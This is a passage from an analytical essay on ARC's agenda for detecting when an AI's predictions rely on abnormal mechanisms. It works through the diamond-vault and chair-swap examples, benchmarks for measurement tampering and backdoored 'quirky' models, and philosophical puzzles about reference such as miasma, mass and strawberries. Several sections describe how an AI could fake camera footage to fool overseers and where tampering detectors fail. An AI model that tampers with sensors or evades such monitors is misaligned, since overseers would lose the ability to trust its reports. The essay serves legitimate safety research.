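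3. When the predictor forecasts that the diamond will appear safe under a new plan, they test whether the same explanation accounts for this forecast too.
4. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as suspect, even though the forecast footage looks perfect.

The explanation in the second step has to be mechanistic, meaning it starts from the predictor's weights and inputs. "The predictor forecasts a steady diamond because its developers trained it to match reality" is true, but it would be just as true of a forecast of faked footage. Nobody expects to prove from a large network's weights that diamonds stay put, so ARC wants a heuristic argument, which makes a reasonable case that new information could overturn. People wouldn't need to understand the argument, as long as a program could find and apply it.

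Suppose the normal explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. During a heist, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, so the picture doesn't change. The explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms wasn't stable. ARC argues that it fails even if the replacement is a perfect replica, with every atom in the right position. Atoms in a diamond normally stay where they are because small disturbances aren't strong enough to dislodge them, but the robber has caused an enormous disturbance that happens to result in the same arrangement.

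Christiano draws a stronger conclusion from this version of the chair swap. If a robber does something and the diamond continues to appear on camera for the normal reason, it seems plausible to define what the robber did as "not stealing the diamond". The explanation of why the diamond appears on camera would then answer the question about identity, whereas in the chair case the explanation was a way of avoiding it.

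This definition probably doesn't settle the slow exchange of atoms. When the machine removes a carbon atom, the neighbouring atoms stay in place, keep the gap open, and hold the new atom that the machine puts there. The crystal's stability therefore explains most of why the stone keeps its shape, even while the machine replaces all of it, and the machine explains the rest. Whether the stone looks the same "for the normal reason" is then about as unclear as whether it is the same stone, although the reporter can still describe what the crystal and the machine each contribute.

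ARC also suggests a toy problem set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that moves diagonally by one square every four steps. Two sensors sit fifty squares apart on a diagonal. In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has triggered both. In a new case, two separate gliders trigger the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. The task is to distinguish this case from the trusted ones.

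The glider is a useful example because it has no material of its own. The cells never move, and after a few steps the glider consists of different cells, so it resembles the chair as the field-based AI would see it. One glider still differs clearly from two, because each stage of a single glider produces the next. But the difference is clear only in simple histories. Some Life patterns absorb a glider and send out another, and a person could know every cell of such a history and still be unsure whether to call it one glider or two.

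### How much the normal reasons explain

A real predictor probably has more than one reason for predicting that a diamond will look safe. ARC therefore considers a simplified case with *N* separate reasons, which account for the appearance with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ in the trusted data. Some of these reasons may be bad, because developers can't be certain that their data contain no tampering. But if they have been careful, they may be confident that the bad reasons account for at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the cases.

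A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if it covers everything except that small fraction:

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k .$$

For a new plan, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of why the diamond appears safe. If even this set explains the appearance, the plan passes. Otherwise, the method assumes the worst.

For example, suppose that in 90 per cent of the trusted cases nobody tried to steal the diamond, in 9.99 per cent a guard scared a thief away, and in 0.01 per cent an unnoticed fault froze the picture. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 per cent. The first two reasons form a plausibly good set, so a new case that depends on a frozen picture fails, even though nobody labelled frozen pictures as bad. Every plausibly good set includes the guard, so a new case that depends on the guard passes.

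The method can also reject ordinary cases. Suppose a billion mechanisms each account for a billionth of the trusted cases, and $\varepsilon$ is also a billionth. The method can then leave out any one mechanism, and an ordinary case that depends on it will look suspicious. ARC regards such false alarms as manageable, since developers can choose a smaller $\varepsilon$ if their data are clean enough.

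The formula requires an explanation that is already divided into separate reasons, and the result depends on how it is divided. ARC says that choosing a partial explanation has to resemble choosing terms from a sum. The test would be useless if a partial explanation could include or exclude any individual case. The method also measures how much of an appearance the normal reasons explain, so a half-rebuilt chair might get a middling score. Someone would have to decide how low a score is too low, much as the diamond's owner had to decide how many original atoms were enough.

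### What detectors have managed so far

ARC has no working algorithm for finding these explanations, so the experiments use cruder signs that a model is doing something unusual. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the non-profit AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, provided an early set of tests. It introduced four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether something happened. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted part of each dataset, but in the untrusted part they are sometimes all positive when the truth is negative. A detector has to separate these fake positives from real ones without seeing the true answers for the untrusted part.

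One dataset implements the SmartVault in code. Each example is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond object. The measurements are the greatest shine and hardness of any object in the list, and whether the list's printed description mentions a diamond. The dataset has eight variants, each with 5,000 trusted training examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent are fake positives and 40 per cent real positives. The diamond counts as safe if the list contains any diamond object when the program ends. This definition avoids the chair problem, because a program that replaced the original diamond with another would still count as a success.

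Roger and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive ranks above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Among the methods they tried, "dirtiness probing" is closest to ARC's idea. It trains a simple classifier on the model's internal states to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that the classifier will rate fake positives as less like the trusted ones than unfamiliar real successes are.

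Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. According to the paper's discussion, none of them came close to a model trained on the true answers, but according to a summary table, all four did. A second dataset contains stories, written by a language model, in which an AI with a profit target sometimes plans to deceive the auditors instead of earning the money. Three methods beat the baselines there but were far from perfect. In a dataset about whether computer programs are correct, the simple baselines did better than the new methods. Roger and colleagues considered the diamond dataset their least realistic, so success on it is weak evidence of success in harder settings.

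Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested anomaly detection more directly in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained an "Alice-like" name and to use a faulty rule when it contained a "Bob-like" name. They then trained detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, as examples of normal behavior, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

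One of the standard detectors measures how far the model's internal state *h* is from the average trusted state $\mu$, taking into account how much the trusted states vary in each direction (which the matrix $\Sigma$ records):

$$d(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)} .$$

A large distance means the model is in an unusual state, but the reason for its answer may still be ordinary. Other detectors came closer to identifying reasons by estimating how much altering particular parts of the model's computation would change the answer.

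The table shows average AUROC scores across the detectors for four kinds of question.

| Question | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The best detectors were almost perfect on arithmetic. On many other tasks they did little better than guessing, especially with Llama, the more capable of the two models. Llama had failed to learn the two behaviours for some tasks, which left nothing to detect, but this doesn't explain the poor scores in the last two rows. The population questions also had an accidental flaw. "True" was the correct answer to all of the easy ones and none of the hard ones, so even an honest answer to a hard question differed from all the normal examples the detectors were trained on.

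Averaged over all the tasks, the best detector that learned only from trusted data scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Also giving detectors unlabelled test examples raised the best scores to 0.94 and 0.79. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful in low-stakes settings, but need to improve before anyone relies on them in high-stakes ones.

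The result most relevant to the chair concerns questions on which Alice and Bob agree because Bob's faulty rule happens to give the right answer. Nobody could tell from the answer alone which method the model used. Yet on Mistral, the best detector trained only on trusted data scored 0.86 on these questions, about the same as its 0.84 on questions where the two disagree. The best detector that also saw unlabelled test examples scored 0.93 when they agreed and 0.96 when they disagreed. So a detector can sometimes detect that a correct-looking output was produced by a different method.

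However, the detectors may have responded to the names rather than the reasoning. Detection was easier on almost every task in an earlier version of the test, which used a single name for each behaviour. Johnston and colleagues made the test harder by using sixteen names of each kind and testing on names the detectors had never seen. Even so, a model must keep track of whether a name is Alice-like or Bob-like to choose its method, and a detector could learn to spot that. The detectors based on altering the computation did worse overall, even though they might seem better placed to find the actual reason, but they sometimes did modestly better than guessing where the others didn't.

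The most recent work, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), still relies on artificial test cases. It uses models with backdoors, which behave differently when a particular trigger appears in their input, because researchers can't readily obtain models that have come to reason deceptively on their own. They hope that methods that catch backdoors will also catch problems that arise naturally. The detector only has to notice that an unusual mechanism is active and pass the case on for closer examination. That suits a borderline case like the swapped chair, where the overseer mostly needs to know that there is something to look into.

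### When an honest success has a new cause

A detector that flags every new cause will flag good ones too. ARC describes three ways the diamond might appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, the AI stops a thief with a clever defence, or someone interferes with the sensors. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, the clever defence is as new as the interference. The detector may then "work too well" and flag the defence as readily as the interference. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's 2022 post, thinks the typical important case is one where we want an AI to do things for unusual reasons.

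One of Christiano's proposed solutions uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody tries to steal the diamond, or the AI defends it, both readings look good because the diamond is safe. When someone interferes with the sensors, the diamond's safety doesn't explain either reading. The method therefore looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but for as little as possible of their agreement. After an honest defence, any explanation of either reading has to include the diamond's safety, which also explains why the readings agree. After interference, it may be possible to explain each reading without explaining the agreement.

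A more recent proposal relies on the fact that interference can be fragile. Removing half the steps of an honest plan might make the diamond vanish, but all the cameras would show it missing. Removing half the steps of a plan to deceive the cameras might make them contradict one another. A predictor that could forecast the results of such incomplete plans might therefore reveal the deception. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, likes the idea but points out that a thief might attack the cameras too. An honest AI would then have to defend each camera. Removing half of that defence would leave the cameras disagreeing, and the honest plan would look deceptive. ARC had no answer to this when Matolcsi left.

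Both proposals rely on disagreement between sensors, so it isn't clear that either would detect a swap for an identical chair. The camera and a set of scales would agree about the new chair because it really is there and looks and weighs the same as the old one. Removing half the plan wouldn't expose the swap either, because if someone took the old chair away and never brought the new one, every sensor would show an empty space. Comparing readings from 7:05 and 7:06 would help only if the method could trace the causal path between them. Even after a swap, the old chair's appearance is a cause of both readings, because the person who chose the replacement matched it to the original.

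These proposals may therefore reduce false alarms by no longer handling the case that ARC started with. That would hardly matter for a chair, since the replacement works just as well, but it would matter a great deal when an owner wants the original and not a copy.

Matolcsi expects false alarms to be common. In one example, a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond drops back into place. Matolcsi can't see how to draw a boundary that would count this as the diamond staying in the vault for the usual reason but count sensor tampering as unusual. Others at ARC agreed that such an outlandish case would probably set off a detector that had only trusted examples to go on, but they thought milder novelties would not. Matolcsi suspected that even an unfamiliar kind of drill might set it off. Without an algorithm to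 test, it was hard to say exactly what they disagreed about.

### How finely to describe a reason

Whether two events have the same reason depends on how finely one describes them. At the finest level, the chair looks the same at 7:06 for a different reason every evening, because different light reaches the camera. At a coarse enough level, the untouched chair and the swapped one may look the same for the same reason, for example that someone wanted the overseer to see an unchanged chair. ARC needs a level of description between these, and it can't be chosen just because it gives the desired answers.

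Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, shows how hard it is to avoid coarse descriptions. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the shop has competent employees whose job is to stock it. They don't know where the food comes from or who drove the lorry, and in a world full of agents they could hardly explain anything without such shortcuts. But the explanation that a very competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond fits an AI that fakes what the cameras show as well as it fits one that guards the diamond. If ARC's method accepted this explanation as the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, it would not detect the deception. Matolcsi never found out how far ARC meant to allow such explanations.

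A related objection concerns facts that have no explanation inside a model. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words often occur together in its training data, but the full explanation of why they do lies outside the model. Any method has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also takes as given that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it has explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi doubted that ARC could find a principled way to distinguish these cases.

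One ARC researcher replied that the biggest objections included false alarms in anomaly detection and the "whole minefield" of facts that a method has to take as given. Someone who had recently returned to ARC gave a bolder reply in 2026. ARC now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. It will take facts as given only if they concern data from outside the system, and it will prefer the simplest sufficient facts. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a sensible learning method wouldn't adopt it as a basic fact about the data.

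That is a reasonable answer about what a method may take for granted, although ARC can't test it until it can explain neural networks in simpler settings. But the answer doesn't give a criterion for when two explanations count as the same, which the chair case requires. The reply mostly agrees with Matolcsi about explanations that appeal to goals. If an AI builds another AI to do a job, the first will itself be unsure whether it can trust the second, and ARC doesn't promise to remove that uncertainty.

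ARC had also tried to simplify the problem by defining an anomaly without mentioning reasons. Given a slow model that is trustworthy and a fast one that may not be, an anomaly is any case in which the fast model does something the slow one wouldn't. A detector has to find such cases without running the slow model. This definition is at least precise, but Matolcsi doubts that it makes the task easier, because the two models may have nothing in common internally. A strong chess program and one that searches every possible line of play will often choose the same move, yet there may be no way to match up their internal workings. The definition also compares only the models' answers, not how they reach them, so it leaves out what made the chair case interesting.

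### Reasons that nobody can tell apart

Even if two reasons are clearly different, it may be impossible to tell in practice which one is at work. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with prime numbers. The Fermat test takes a number *n*, picks a random smaller number *a*, and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod{n},$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. So do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, whichever *a* one picks. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting one from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, all of which happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, since its only prime factor is itself.

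Suppose people know only this test, and think of a prime as whatever makes numbers pass it. They ask a computer for a passing number with some extra property that is rare among primes. The computer may well return a Carmichael number. "Is it prime?" has a determinate answer, which is no, but their test wouldn't reveal it. Similarly, a predictor might forecast a convincing picture of a diamond for either of two reasons, with no practical way to tell from its workings which one applied. ARC concedes that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the diamond is there, and couldn't give an honest answer. But an AI that used the predictor to plan could still do great harm.

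Better tests quickly separate primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a true example of reasons that nobody can tell apart. When ARC published the piece, its author knew of no such example. The author still doubted that any two distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, because that would be a remarkable fact about computation, and because a good test may exist without an automatic way to find it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had a reliable quick one. The author gave about a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of the claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

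If the claim is false, an overseer could still try to make tampering with the sensors harder than protecting the diamond. ARC considers this worth developing but finds it alarming to depend on, because the defenders' greater physical strength might then be the only thing stopping the most capable AIs from tampering.

In a 2026 overview, one of ARC's researchers lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, mostly set aside for now. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. ARC is concentrating on the earlier step of explaining why a model performs well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still believes that such explanations would help developers to train models according to the causes of what they observe, but says that ARC has done little recent work on how. He gives ARC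 about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and thinks that if the attempt is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

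## A question about miasma put to an AI that knows about germs

In the chair example, the overseer's ordinary explanation is usually true, because on most evenings nothing has happened to the chair. Christiano and colleagues also consider an overseer whose ordinary explanation is never quite true. This overseer thinks that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. The AI's model of the world contains no miasma, only viruses that change how human cells behave.

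Suppose ten people fall ill after a party, and the overseer's only explanation for people falling ill together is miasma. If the guests infected one another, ARC wants the reporter to answer that miasma was present. Now suppose instead that a bioterrorist looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it. The overseer might well blame miasma again, but ARC doesn't want the reporter to agree.

ARC offers these verdicts as intuitions, with "fuzzier boundaries" than in the chair case. It wouldn't accept a wrong answer about miasma as a counterexample to a training method, because people's model of miasma isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements. ARC therefore considers working out what the reporter should say a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

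The real miasma theory was richer than that. *Structural realism beyond physics* (Tulodziecki, 2016) reports that its supporters thought rotting organic matter gave off noxious odours that caused disease. By the mid-nineteenth century they had detailed accounts of which materials were worst, and of how weather, overcrowding and a person's constitution affected the illness. The medical statistician William Farr added a separate "zymotic material" for each disease, which became airborne by interacting with miasma. Supporters of the theory could therefore say quite definite things about miasma. But much of what they said was false, and a more detailed theory has more ways of failing to match anything real. So ARC seems right that the question is unclear, though not because the overseer has too little to say about miasma.

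### Naming whatever causes the pattern

ARC's verdicts follow the principle that a word should refer to whatever really produces the pattern people use it to explain. Something real makes guests fall ill together and lets the overseer judge confidently about miasma, so the reporter should call that thing miasma. The poisoner produces the same pattern only "by coincidence", since if he had chosen different victims, they would not have all been at the same party.

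According to the causal theory of reference, a similar idea in philosophy, a scientific term can name the cause of certain effects even if scientists have false beliefs about that cause. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* explains the usual complaint, which is that this makes reference too easy. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. If "phlogiston" meant "whatever causes combustion", they were talking about oxygen, and it is trivially true that phlogiston exists. By the same reasoning, miasma exists as long as something makes people fall ill together.

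Stathis Psillos's repair adds a condition. A term refers to *x* if and only if

$$x \text{ causes } \phi \quad\text{and}\quad D(x),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the phenomena and *D* describes how *x* is meant to bring them about. Oxygen helps things burn, but not in the way that chemists thought phlogiston did, so "phlogiston" doesn't refer to oxygen. The difficulty, which Psillos recognises, is how much to put into *D*. If it contains too much, nothing satisfies it, and if it contains too little, reference is too easy again.

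The party shows how much depends on this. The table gives the answer to "Was miasma present?" under three possible meanings of the word.

| What made the guests ill | The usual cause of such outbreaks | Something harmful in the air | Vapour from rotting matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu passed from guest to guest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germs in the drinking water | Yes | No | No |
| Poison in the food | No | No | No |
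| Poison gas let into the room | No | Yes | No |

ARC's two verdicts are correct under either of the first two meanings, as long as the poisoner poisons the food. If the poisoner uses gas, the guests really have breathed bad air, and in some ways the case fits the word "miasma" better than flu does. But gas isn't what usually makes guests ill, so ARC's principle suggests that the answer is still no.

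Hilary Putnam proposed that when a speaker's description turns out to be wrong, we should give the speaker the benefit of the doubt and assume they would accept a reasonable correction. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was wrong, but he would have accepted corrections, and later did, so he was talking about electrons. Putnam thought that no reasonable correction would turn a description of phlogiston into one of oxygen. As Hao objects, it isn't clear what makes a correction reasonable.

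### What a better-informed overseer would say

Putnam's test depends partly on what speakers would say once they knew better. This suggests a different principle from ARC's, that the right answer to any question is the one a fully informed overseer would give. There is some support for this in ARC's own report. Christiano and colleagues introduce the problem with facts that would change our evaluation of a plan if we learned them, and their test for a narrow question already appeals to an informed person.

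The two standards give the same answer about the stolen diamond, and also about poison in the food, since an overseer who knew about the poison wouldn't blame miasma. They give different answers about the flu, because an overseer who learns germ theory may well say there was no miasma at the party and never has been any, whereas ARC wants the reporter to answer yes.

Under ARC's definition, the informed overseer's "no" isn't clearly the right answer. The definition also requires the question to be meaningful to the overseer already, presumably in their present language, and someone who gives up the word "miasma" after learning about viruses has changed that language. If the informed person instead tries to keep the old meaning, they know that the guests caught something partly through the air and that it didn't come from rotting matter. The old meaning never settled which of these features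 mattered more, because nobody who used the word expected to find one without the other. The answer is then unclear even to someone who understands what happened, so the question isn't narrow. This supports ARC's decision not to count the case, but it also means that "yes" is at best the more useful answer, not the only correct one.

ARC's answers are more useful in one important way, because they let an overseer who can ask only about miasma tell an epidemic from a murder. A reporter that followed the informed overseer would answer no after both the flu and the poisoning.

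But "yes" could also mislead. A host who hears that miasma was present may open the windows, which helps against flu, and then search the drains, which doesn't. The host may also send the sick guests home to their families, because people thought miasma was a local hazard and not something they caught from one another. The reporter would do better to answer that the guests fell ill for the usual reason that many people fall ill together, and that the overseer is partly wrong about what this reason is. The overseer could also ask whether anyone made the guests ill on purpose, which requires no theory of disease.

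Another problem with the informed standard is that people keep some words from mistaken theories and drop others. Antoine Lavoisier gave oxygen a name meaning "acid-former" because he believed that all acids contain it. Some don't, but chemists kept the word. A reporter that aimed at the informed overseer's answer would have to predict both what the overseer would learn and which old words the overseer would still use afterward.

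*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests how developers might aim at such an overseer. In one experiment, models checked sums, and some were given labels stating how suggestible their evaluator was. The labels ranged from 33 to 100 per cent in training and were set to 0 per cent at deployment. Models trained with labels approved 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for models trained without them, although only six of the nine labelled runs learned to follow the labels strongly.

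A suggestible evaluator and a strict one still agree on what makes a sum correct. But a label describing an evaluator who knows everything about disease wouldn't tell the model whether that evaluator still uses the word "miasma". Developers could add this to the label, but they would have to settle the question themselves first. The paper also concedes that a model might discount a label describing a hypothetical evaluator, and a fully informed evaluator would be hypothetical.

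### One word for two quantities

Hartry Field's work on "mass" offers another way to treat the old words. In Newton's physics, mass is a single quantity. Relativity has two that resemble it: an object's proper mass $m_0$, which doesn't depend on its speed, and its relativistic mass

$$m = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

which grows as its speed *v* approaches the speed of light *c*. Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, argued that nothing determines which of these Newtonians were talking about. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Field thinks we should see the word as "partially referring" to both.

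As with Fine's sharpenings, a Newtonian's statement about mass is then true or false only when both quantities give the same answer. Suppose a Newtonian overseer asks whether a crate on an aeroplane has a mass of more than ten kilograms. At 300 metres a second, the two quantities differ by about five parts in ten trillion, so the question almost always has a determinate answer. But if the overseer asks whether a particle travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light has more mass than it had at rest, there is no determinate answer, because the particle's proper mass is unchanged and its relativistic mass is two-thirds greater.

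Newtonians believed that mass doesn't depend on speed, which is true only of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. As with Fine's pink and red blob, a reporter could decline to call either statement true or false and still deny that both are true.

Field's view therefore implies a fairly simple policy for the reporter. It should answer normally when the answer is the same for both quantities, and otherwise explain that the word covers two things and report each of them. Papineau (1996) suggests that the second part would seldom be needed, because although scientific terms have imprecise definitions, this doesn't normally make it indeterminate what they refer to. When it does, Papineau's remedy is to tighten the definition.

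The diamond's owner could make the question precise by deciding how many atoms had to remain, because the owner already knew what atoms were. But a Newtonian can't choose between proper and relativistic mass without learning some relativity. The AI would have to teach them, and narrow elicitation doesn't include explaining new concepts.

The history of "mass" also makes the informed overseer look less reliable. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, describes how relativistic mass had fallen out of use over the previous fifteen years, until people who preferred proper mass just called it "mass". The change came partly from the habits of particle physicists and partly from arguments about which definition would confuse beginners less. A Newtonian who learned relativity before the change might have said that the fast particle had gained mass, while one who learned it afterwards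 might have said that it hadn't. Yet the particle would have behaved the same way in both cases, and both Newtonians would have started with the same question.

"Miasma" is harder to handle than "mass" because there are only poor candidates for what it refers to, whereas "mass" has two good ones. A later version of Field's idea, the disjunctive account, lets a term refer partly to something and partly to nothing. "Miasma was present" would then be unclear after the flu and false after someone poisoned the food, so the reporter could still tell the overseer that the two cases differ. *Partial reference, scientific realism and possible worlds* finds a serious weakness in this account, which is that nobody can separate the descriptions that fix a term's reference from those that people merely associate with it. As a result, old theories containing such terms come out true a priori, as if no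 experiment could have counted against them. The difficulty of separating the descriptions is close to Psillos's problem of what to put into *D*.

### The same word on different occasions

Philip Kitcher asks what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) restates a view first published in 1978, that the same word can refer to different things on different occasions. Scientists generally intend to refer to what others refer to, to natural kinds, and to things they can specify. These intentions sometimes conflict, and which one determines what the word refers to may vary from one occasion to another. The right interpretation is the one that best explains why the speaker said what they did.

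The standard example is phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that was "five or six times better than common air" for breathing and burning. He called it dephlogisticated air because he thought it supported burning so well by containing no phlogiston, which let it absorb more of it. On Kitcher's view, "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen when Priestley used it for the gas in the jar, but to nothing when he used it to mean air with the phlogiston removed. Hao agrees about the gas in the jar, largely because Priestley's method still isolates oxygen.

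How the reporter should answer a question about miasma therefore depends on why the overseer is asking. Someone who points at ten sick guests and asks "Was it miasma?" may mean whatever usually makes people fall ill together, in which case the answer is yes. If the same person is thinking of buying a house and asks "Is there miasma coming off that marsh?", they probably mean a poisonous vapour, and the answer is no. So ARC's "yes" could be right for the party but wrong for other questions about miasma.

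But the host at the party might also own a marsh, and want to know both what happened and whether to drain it. Then it is hard to say which intention best explains the question. The reporter could ask which one was meant, but the overseer doesn't yet know that the two differ.

People who know all the relevant chemistry also disagree about what the old terms meant. Hricko argues that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen, and that taking it to refer to free electrons distorts the past by reading later ideas into it. If interpreters can't agree on such cases, a fully informed overseer may not have a single answer for the reporter to give.

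### Cholera and height above the Thames

ARC's principle works only if the AI's model contains something that corresponds to the overseer's word. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) has a theorem that seems to help. If an old theory and its replacement both succeed in the same area, under certain natural conditions the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond, in that area, to terms of the new theory. The paper's examples are phlogiston and mass.

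Miasma is a difficult case for this sort of optimism. Farr reasoned that miasma thins as it rises, so cholera should kill fewer people on higher ground. His figures for London, which Tulodziecki reproduces, fit a simple rule in which the death rate at the second-lowest level is half the rate at the lowest, the death rate at the third is a third of it, and so on.

| Height above the Thames | Cholera deaths per 10,000 people | Farr's rule |
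|---|---|---|
| Under 20 feet | 102 | 102 |
| 20 to 40 feet | 65 | 51 |
| 40 to 60 feet | 34 | 34 |
| 60 to 80 feet | 27 | 26 |
| 80 to 100 feet | 22 | 20 |
| 100 feet | 17 | 17 |

Yet cholera spreads mainly through contaminated water, and the low-lying districts tended to have dirtier water. There was no cloud that thinned out with height. Tulodziecki argues that Farr's predictions relied on structures that germ theory abandoned, but does not conclude that this refutes the view that such structures generally survive.

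Suppose a Londoner of the time had asked an AI whether there was less miasma on the hill. If "miasma" means whatever produced Farr's pattern, the answer is yes, and that answer would have helped the Londoner choose a safer house. But it would have become dangerous advice as soon as someone pumped dirty river water up the hill, even though the air there was still fresh.

In *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, Rivat (2025) proposes that in physics we judge whether a term refers only within the range of conditions where its theory is accurate. A reporter could do the same with "miasma", using the word while London kept its usual water supply and stopping once the pipes changed. If an AI's plan involved rebuilding the pipes, it would take the overseer outside that range. The overseer would then do better to ask how many people on the hill will catch cholera, which doesn't require either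 of them to have the right theory of its cause.

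## A strawberry made from scratch

A question about miasma rests on a mistaken theory of disease, but ARC thinks that even a plain question about a strawberry can lack a clear answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. The AI assembles something from raw matter that looks right on camera. They don't require the reporter to answer "Is that really a strawberry?" correctly, because it isn't clear which patterns of atoms count as a strawberry.

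The question is unclear in a second way. Even if everyone agreed how closely the object had to resemble a farm strawberry, they might disagree about whether a perfect copy that never grew on a plant counts.

### Yudkowsky's strawberries

Strawberries were already a stock example in AI alignment. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used them to discuss how to teach an AI what its goal is about. An AI that sees strawberries through a webcam receives only pixels, but its teacher means the things that cause those pixels. An AI that learned to aim for the pixels themselves might just put a picture of a strawberry in front of its webcam.

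A longer version of the problem, Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, adds two people. One puts objects in front of the webcam, and the other presses a button when they see a strawberry on the pedestal. The AI has to work out what the button presses have in common. They might track strawberries, things that make the second person think of strawberries, or anything that leads to a press. The last fits the data best because it also covers accidents, such as the second person slipping on a banana peel and pressing the button for a scarf, which no theory about strawberries would predict. Labelling mistakes favour a human simulator in the same way, and ARC's report cites this entry when discussing them.

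Yudkowsky set aside the question of what "strawberry" should mean. A companion entry, *identify goal concept*, assumes that people have a good enough idea of what they intend "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". But a search over plans can find a deceptive object even if nobody wanted one.

In *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (2018), a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, Yudkowsky makes the task harder by asking for two strawberries that are identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level. The AI would have to invent its own biotechnology to make them, yet the task is clearly possible. Yudkowsky thinks that getting an AI to do this "without destroying the whole damned universe" is at least 90 per cent of the work of alignment. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds the condition that the AI must then do nothing else. He explains that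 copying the cells requires a capable AI. If it copies a strawberry and not something else, its developers have managed to direct it, and if it then stops, it probably accepts limits on what it does.

The words "cellular but not molecular" specify how close the copy has to be, which ARC's request leaves open. No ordinary plant grows two strawberries with matching cells, so the AI has to manufacture at least one. An overseer who insisted that both strawberries grow on a plant would have to reject every successful attempt.

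### Tracing the strawberry back

As with the chair, ARC leaves the doubtful word alone and asks why things look as they do. For the strawberry, it keeps asking.

1. Why does the camera show a strawberry? Normally, because there is a strawberry on the plate. Here it is unclear whether the object counts as one, so it is also unclear whether this explanation is true.
2. Why is the object like a strawberry? Normally, because someone picked it from a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled it by methods the overseer couldn't understand, that explanation is plainly false. The best answer in the overseer's terms may be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond the overseer's understanding happened.
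3. If someone did pick it from a plant, why is the plant like a strawberry plant? The AI might have built the plant too, complete with the right DNA. Normally, though, a strawberry plant has its properties because it grew from the seed of another one.
4. The same question applies to the parent plant, and to its parent, until the chain reaches a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. ARC thinks there is no ambiguity about that plant.

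ARC gives no formula, but the method amounts to a recursive definition:

$$
\begin{aligned}
C_0 &= \{\text{strawberry plants alive before the AI did anything strange}\},\\
C_{n+1} &= \{\text{plants that grew normally from a seed of a plant in } C_n\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

A fruit passes if someone picked it from a plant in one of these sets. The word "strawberry" appears only in the first line, where it applies to plants that everyone would call strawberry plants. After that, the overseer only has to understand what it means for a plant to grow normally from a seed.

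Christiano and colleagues contrast this with approaches that try to learn which patterns of atoms are strawberries. Such a classifier must draw a boundary between strawberries and every other object an AI could build, including objects unlike anything in its training data. A search for objects that the classifier accepts will then tend to find ones it accepts wrongly. Tracing an object's history avoids the need for this boundary, but the reporter must still recognise a normally growing plant in a model that may contain only fields or particles. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* suggests that its approach to identifying gliders would work just as well for identifying "strawberry" within a model of quantum field theory.

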